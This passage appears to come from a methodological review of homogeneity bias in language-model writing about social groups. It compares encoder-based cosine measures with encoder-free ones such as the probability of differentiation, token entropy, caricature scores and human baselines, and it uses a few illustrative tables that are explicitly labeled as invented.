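None of these three studies of text encoders measured whether equally varied sets of texts about different groups get equal scores. Face recognition research comes closer because its test photographs are labeled by person. *DenseFace* (2026) reports that the average cosine between photographs of different people varies by racial group. A text encoder could have the same problem, but researchers have no equally simple record of which stories portray different kinds of people.

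### A comparison across 13 languages

Similarly, an encoder trained mostly on English may place texts in another language closer together. Davey and colleagues therefore ran their comparison of language models and human writers with three encoders, and again with a measure that needs no encoder. That measure is the share of four-character sequences that two answers have in common.

By this measure, pairs of answers from the same model had a similarity of 0.275, compared with 0.133 for pairs of answers from different people. The models' answers were more alike in all 13 languages and with every encoder, so the finding doesn't depend on how an encoder handles a particular language. Capping every answer at 500 characters made little difference.

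The ranking of languages by the gap between models and humans is less certain. With the main encoder, the gap ranged from 0.076 in Basque to 0.270 in Russian. The three encoders produced similar rankings, with correlations of 0.76 to 0.85, but the correlation with the character-based ranking was only 0.38. Basque had the smallest gap under every measure.

With so few languages, the 95% confidence interval for that correlation runs from about −0.2 to 0.8, so the rankings may agree better than they seem to. The character measure isn't neutral between languages either, because four characters carry much more meaning in Chinese than in Spanish. Still, the result shows that several encoders can agree on a ranking that a different kind of measure does not confirm. Comparing social groups by H is more like ranking the languages than like comparing models with people within one language, because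 the words that differ between the groups may themselves affect the score.

### Swapping labels

A label-swap test measures the encoder's contribution by changing only the group words. The researcher takes the stories about Hispanic people, replaces "Hispanic" with "White", encodes them again and recomputes H. The stories about White people get the opposite change. Invented results might look like this:

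| Stories originally about | H with the label "Hispanic" | H with the label "White" |
|---|---|---|
| Hispanic people | 0.880 | 0.876 |
| White people | 0.874 | 0.870 |

The published gap would be 0.880 − 0.870 = 0.010. Changing the label in a fixed set of stories changes H by 0.004, which is the encoder's contribution. With the same label on both sets, a gap of 0.006 remains, which must come from the rest of the text. If the label had a different effect in the two rows, the encoder's response to the label would depend on the stories' content, and no single correction would be right.

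Replacing group words takes some care. *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance* (2026) gives rules for swapping gender words and the words "black" and "white". The rules make all the replacements at once, so "men and women" becomes "women and men", and they replace "her" with "him" or "his" depending on the neighboring words. They leave phrases such as "White House" and "white wine" unchanged. One of the printed stories in the founding study mentions a man's "white hair", which a careless swap would turn into "Hispanic hair". The rules do not change names or indirect clues, so a swap could produce a story about a "White" woman named Guadalupe.

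Researchers who swap names between groups also need to know how much H changes when they swap names within the same group. *Small Changes, Large Consequences* (2025), a study of hiring, uses this control. It replaces a White woman's name with either a Black woman's name or another White woman's name and compares the results. It matches the names by how often they occur in a large text corpus.

No published study of homogeneity bias appears to have swapped labels in fixed texts and measured the change in H. The book summaries with Spanish, French and Indian names are the closest substitute. The masking test has been run only on the founding study's texts and only with BERT. It could be repeated with mpnet, removing names and pronouns as well as labels, without any new stories.

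### Texts of known variety

Researchers could also test an encoder on human-written texts whose variety they know in advance. They could collect a set of stories that mention no group, then insert a different group label into each copy of the set. This guarantees equal variety, although some of the stories may sound unnatural. Alternatively, they could ask people to write deliberately varied and deliberately repetitive sets about each group. Tevet and Berant collected such sets, but not about social groups. These stories would read more naturally, but independent readers would have to confirm that the sets about different groups were equally varied.

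A fair encoder would give equally varied sets of stories the same H whichever group they described. H should also fall by the same amount for every group when the writers move from repetitive to varied stories, because an encoder could score two groups equally at one level of variety and unequally at another. No study appears to have tested either condition for social groups.

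## Whether other measures find the same group differences

When a generator's answers are only a word or two long, researchers can count how often each answer occurs, which avoids any distortion from an encoder. Lee and Lai (2024) did this in *Probability of Differentiation Reveals Brittleness of Homogeneity Bias in Large Language Models* to check the finding that ChatGPT portrays minorities as more alike than White Americans. Both had worked on the founding study by Lee and colleagues, which reported that finding.

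### The chance that two answers differ

Lee and Lai had GPT-4 use a single word or expression to complete sentences about 18 everyday activities, including sports, commuting and shopping. The person in each sentence had a first name that signaled race and gender. They used 15 names for each of the founding study's eight groups and collected 50 completions per name for each activity, a total of 6,000 per activity.

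Their measure, the probability of differentiation, is the chance that two randomly chosen answers differ. Social psychologists use it to study how varied people think a group is. If *p*ᵢ is the share of answers that are answer *i*, then

*P* = 1 − Σ *p*ᵢ²

Suppose 80% of the answers about one group's sports are basketball, 10% are tennis and 10% are golf. Then *P* is 1 − (0.64 + 0.01 + 0.01) = 0.34. If the answers about another group are spread evenly over four sports, *P* is 0.75.

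This is Rao's quadratic entropy with a dissimilarity of 0 for identical answers and 1 for all others. It needs no encoder but ignores meaning, so it treats "car" and "automobile" as no more alike than "car" and "bicycle."

When Lee and Lai averaged over the 18 activities, they found no significant difference between White Americans and any of the three minority groups, or between men and women. The gaps for single activities could be large, but they went in both directions. GPT-4's answers about shopping were less varied for women than for men (0.30 versus 0.55), while its answers about commuting were more varied for women (0.34 versus 0.14).

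Lee and Lai count 17 of the 18 gender gaps as real differences, which is too many. They resampled the names 1,000 times to estimate the uncertainty, which is a sound method. But they ran *t*-tests that treated the 1,000 resampled values as separate observations, so extra resampling alone could make almost any gap significant. Dividing each gap by its standard error instead leaves eight significant gender gaps. Women's answers are less varied in four of them and men's in the other four.

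The same correction weakens the evidence on race. The largest gap in the expected direction between African and White Americans, for grooming, is about 1.8 standard errors from zero, while the largest in the opposite direction, for commuting, is about 4.3. For Asian and Hispanic Americans, there is at least one gap of more than 2.5 standard errors in each direction.

### Changing one word in the prompt

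Lee and Lai repeated the experiment with "individual" in place of "person" in the prompts. They compared 72 differences and expected about 83% of the new confidence intervals to contain the original result, but only seven did. They concluded that homogeneity bias is brittle, meaning that trivial changes to a prompt can alter it.

Those confidence intervals are far too narrow, for the same reason that the *t*-tests found too many differences. The table gives the probability of differentiation for the eight activities with a significant gender gap in the original experiment.

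| Activity | Men, "person" | Women, "person" | Men, "individual" | Women, "individual" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sports | 0.66 | 0.75 | 0.63 | 0.73 |
| Drinking | 0.63 | 0.69 | 0.57 | 0.66 |
| Commuting | 0.14 | 0.34 | 0.06 | 0.14 |
| Video games | 0.70 | 0.78 | 0.70 | 0.79 |
| Going online | 0.55 | 0.37 | 0.59 | 0.68 |
| Reading | 0.79 | 0.68 | 0.71 | 0.76 |
| Working or studying | 0.89 | 0.86 | 0.85 | 0.81 |
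| Shopping | 0.55 | 0.30 | 0.75 | 0.51 |

Six of the eight gaps kept their direction. The gap for going online reversed by more than chance would explain, so the wording can matter a great deal. But "brittle" is too strong for the gender gaps as a whole. GPT-4 seems to have had fairly stable gaps for particular activities, some favoring men and some favoring women.

Three other follow-ups changed the generator, how the group was signaled, or the type of prompt. The table gives averages over 18 prompts for all four follow-ups.

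| Follow-up | Black | Asian | Hispanic | White | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Individual" for "person" | 0.59 | 0.56 | 0.59 | 0.58 | 0.57 | 0.60 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| Written group labels | 0.59 | 0.45 | 0.49 | 0.58 | 0.78 | 0.76 |
| Open-ended prompts | 0.55 | 0.58 | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.59 | 0.56 |

The open-ended prompts, such as one asking what a named person likes to do, produced the only significant overall gap. Answers about men were more varied in 17 of the 18 prompts, although the average gap was just 0.03. All the prompts used the same names, so an unrepresentative set of names could have skewed the results for every prompt in the same direction.

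The largest race gaps came from written labels. GPT-4 gave the same drink for Hispanic Americans every time and the same sport almost every time. Averaged over activities, answers about Asian and Hispanic Americans were less varied than answers about White Americans, as in the founding study, but answers about African Americans were not. The gaps differed so much between activities that none of the average gaps is statistically significant.

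Lee and Lai suggest that the bias in earlier studies may have come from the encoders. Their results are weak evidence for this because, as they acknowledge, a one-word answer leaves out most of what could make two stories alike, including plot, phrasing and sentence structure. They also did not directly test the original study's finding, since none of their experiments used its combination of GPT-3.5 and written labels.

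The results are evidence against a general tendency to associate minorities and women with a narrower range of activities. The topic shares in the founding study are also evidence against it, because the texts about White Americans were not clearly more varied in topic than those about minorities.

A stronger test would apply both kinds of measure to the same stories. Readers could record each character's job, goal and fate without knowing the character's group, and researchers could then calculate the probability of differentiation for each attribute. If the groups scored equally on all three but still differed in cosine similarity, the difference would have to come from something else in the texts or from the encoder.

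### Higher cosines, equal uncertainty

Lee and Jeon used 200 story templates to compare cosine similarity with token entropy, which measures how predictably a generator chooses its words. By cosine similarity, five of the six generators showed the expected race gap and five showed the expected gender gap, though some gaps were small enough to be noise. Token entropy showed almost no difference between groups.

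At each step, a generator assigns a probability *p* to every possible next token. The entropy of that choice is −Σ *p* log₂ *p*, measured in bits. If four tokens are equally likely, the entropy is 2 bits. If one token has a probability of 0.9 and another has 0.1, it is about 0.47 bits. A generator that wrote more predictably about one group would have a lower average entropy for that group.

The first version of the study, from January 2025, supported this explanation for some generators. It tested models that accept images as well as text, and found that GPT-4 Turbo and Llama-3.2 chose tokens more predictably when writing about Black people and women. The revised version used new generators and prompts and reached the opposite conclusion, which is now in its title. The revision shows that the explanation does not hold in general, but it does not show that the earlier measurements were wrong,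 because the generators and prompts had changed.

The revised result may mean that the bias is real and token entropy doesn't detect it. Entropy depends on how many texts a generator might write and how likely each one is, but not on how much they differ. Eight equally likely texts have an entropy of 3 bits whether they reword one plot or have eight unrelated plots.

Averaging over tokens can also hide a difference. If a generator picks a heroine's name from 20 equally likely names for one group but from two for another, the entropy of that choice is 4.3 bits for the first group and 1 bit for the second. Averaged over a 40-token story, the difference is only about 0.08 bits per token.

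Another reason to expect the two measures to disagree is that every cosine compares stories from two different templates, while entropy measures the variety of possible stories for a single template. A generator could write about a determined single mother whether the prompt concerned a moral dilemma or a power outage, while its word choices remained as unpredictable as usual. This repetition across templates would raise the cosines without affecting entropy.

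The cosine gap may instead be partly an artifact. A story about a moral dilemma and one about a power outage have little in common, so a shared group label or a typical first name could account for much of their cosine similarity. Swapping the labels in the finished stories would show how much they contribute.

Both readings are compatible with equal token entropy across groups, so token entropy cannot show which is right. It does rule out the idea that these generators write about Black people and women with much less randomness. Lee and Jeon therefore expect that raising the temperature would help little, and they recommend changing the training data and how models represent groups. That recommendation assumes the cosine gap is a real bias.

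### Caricature

A generator can reduce people to their group identity without making the texts about them more alike. *CoMPosT* (Cheng, Piccardi and Yang, 2023) introduces a measure of caricature for text in which a model speaks as a member of some group, or persona. It defines a caricature as a portrayal that is recognizably about the persona and exaggerates what sets the persona apart.

The method has three steps:

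1. Generate comments by the persona on a topic, comments by an unspecified "person" on the same topic, and comments by the persona on no particular topic.
2. Train a classifier to tell the persona's comments on the topic from the unspecified person's. If it cannot, there is no caricature.
3. Find the words that distinguish the persona's topic-free comments from the unspecified person's comments on the topic. Use the embeddings of sentences containing those words to define a direction that runs from the topic to the persona, and measure how close the persona's comments on the topic lie to it.

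If *c* is the average cosine between a set of comments and that direction, the exaggeration score is

(*c* − *c*ₜ) / (*c*ₚ − *c*ₜ)

where *c*ₜ is the value for the unspecified person's comments on the topic and *c*ₚ is the value for the persona's topic-free comments. With invented values of 0.3 for *c*, 0.1 for *c*ₜ and 0.5 for *c*ₚ, the score is 0.5, so the comments are halfway between discussing the topic and discussing the persona's identity.

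Cheng and colleagues tested GPT-4 with 15 personas. In simulated forum comments, scores were highest for nonbinary, Black, Hispanic, Middle Eastern and conservative personas, and for broad topics such as health. Scores were relatively low for women and Asian people. When asked for a nonbinary person's comment on computers and electronics, GPT-4 tended to write about LGBTQ+ identity.

The high caricature scores for Black and Hispanic personas fit the founding study's race gaps, but the low score for Asian personas does not. The two measures can disagree because a hundred comments could all focus on a persona's identity while describing very different lives, which would give a high caricature score and a low H. A hundred identical comments about car repair would have a low caricature score and a high H. The caricature score for women was low even though some of GPT-4's comments in a woman's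 voice were full of stereotypes, such as delight in a new vacuum cleaner.

This method is not an encoder-free check on homogeneity bias either. Cheng and colleagues used mpnet, one of the encoders from the founding study.

### When real groups differ in variety

Even if a group difference appeared on every measure, it would not prove that a generator misportrays anyone. For example, if women commute in more varied ways than men, the gap in GPT-4's texts about commuting is accurate.

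Surveys can show how varied political opinions are within real groups. *ChatGPT is not A Man but Das Man* (2025) compares models' answers with those of real respondents in the American National Election Studies, a survey of US voters. Its measure, the variation ratio, is the share of a subgroup that does not give the most common answer. On abortion, the ratio was below 0.05 in 40% of the real subgroups, so more than 95% of their members gave the same answer. The ratio was that low in 80% of subgroups for GPT-4 and the largest Llama model tested.

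Some of the agreement among respondents may be due to chance, since a small subgroup can easily look unanimous. But real groups clearly can differ in how varied their opinions are, so a model that gave every group equally varied opinions would misrepresent some of them. The models erred here by making near-unanimity twice as common as it was among the respondents.

Free-form answers are harder to compare with a human standard. For *Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten*, Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson collected human answers to use as that standard. They recruited 3,200 people in the United States across 16 identities based on race, gender, age and disability, including four combinations of race and gender. For each identity, 100 members answered questions as themselves and 100 outsiders answered as they imagined a member would. GPT-4,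 GPT-3.5, Llama 2 and Wizard Vicuna, all models from 2023, then each answered 100 times from the perspective of every identity.

After deleting explicit identity words, Wang and colleagues measured diversity in four ways:

- the share of words and word pairs in an answer that appear in fewer than 5% of the other answers
- the average cosine distance between Sentence-BERT embeddings (1 − H)
- the total variance of those embeddings
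- the number of different positions on a five-point scale that the 100 answers covered.

If the embeddings have length 1, the total variance equals 1 − H, so agreement between those two measures is not independent evidence. The count of rare words and the five-point scale are more independent. However, people placed their own answers on the scale, while GPT-3.5 usually placed the generators' answers. If GPT-3.5 avoids certain positions, the generators' answers will look less varied than they are.

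For nearly every identity, generator and measure, the generators' answers were less varied than those of the group's members. GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 usually covered only three of the five positions. Raising GPT-4's temperature to 1.4 brought its use of rare words up to the human level, but only by making the answers incoherent. Some participants probably used a chatbot themselves (up to 8% in the sets that one of the researchers checked), which would tend to make the human answers look less varied.

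*Culturally uneven urban perception in large language models* (2026) also found that people's descriptions of places varied more than models' descriptions, whether or not the measure used an encoder. With an encoder, the average distance of descriptions to their centroid was 0.734 for people and 0.391 to 0.418 for the models. Without one, the share of distinct two-word sequences was 0.686 for people and 0.337 to 0.392 for the models.

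Homogeneity bias, though, would mean a greater loss of variety for some groups than for others. Wang and colleagues chart diversity scores for each identity but do not test whether the loss is larger for minorities.

Wang and colleagues do report differences between identities in how often the generators sounded more like outsiders than like members. For a question about what life is like as a member of the group, they made 24 comparisons per identity, using six measures with each of the four generators. The answers were significantly closer to the outsiders' imitations in 23 comparisons for White people, 18 for people with impaired vision and 16 for nonbinary people. On political questions, the count was only 15 of 48 for White people but 32 for nonbinary people. The high count for White people on the first question recalls the founding study's stories about White men and privilege. Wang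 and colleagues suggest that White people seldom mention their own race, so much of the text that mentions it comes from others.

### Comparing the shortfalls

A researcher who has human texts for each group can compare how much variety a generator loses for each one. The values of 1 − H here are invented.

| | Human texts | Generated texts | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
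| Group B | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.20 |

Comparison with the human texts shows that the generator removed the same amount of variety from both groups, although its output alone makes it appear biased against group A. Proportionally, group A lost more of its variety than group B (40% versus 33%), so researchers should decide in advance whether to compare absolute or proportional losses.

The human texts also help correct for the encoder's error. If an encoder adds 0.01 to the cosines of both human and generated texts about group A, the absolute loss stays the same. This correction works only if the error is equally large for both kinds of text, which may not be true if, for example, the generator repeats a group label that people rarely use about themselves.

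A human baseline can change the interpretation of a score. In *Anchoring LLM Gender Bias to Human Baselines* (2026), Gemini's answers in English had a stereotyping effect size of 0.80, which would seem large by itself. However, the baseline for people in the United States was 0.98, and Claude and GPT were at or above it. Gemini's answers also covered a narrower range, which may have lowered its score, so the comparison with the baseline requires some care.

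Schaeffer and colleagues call for a pool of human answers to the prompts that models receive, and for a measure of diversity tested against human judgments. For stories about social groups, the pool would need stories by many writers about every group. Those writers might portray some groups as more uniform than others, as the psychology of perceived variability would predict. Comparing a model's stories with theirs would show whether the model exaggerates a human bias. Judging whether the model's portrayal is accurate would instead require information about the groups' actual members, such as their jobs, opinions and daily lives.
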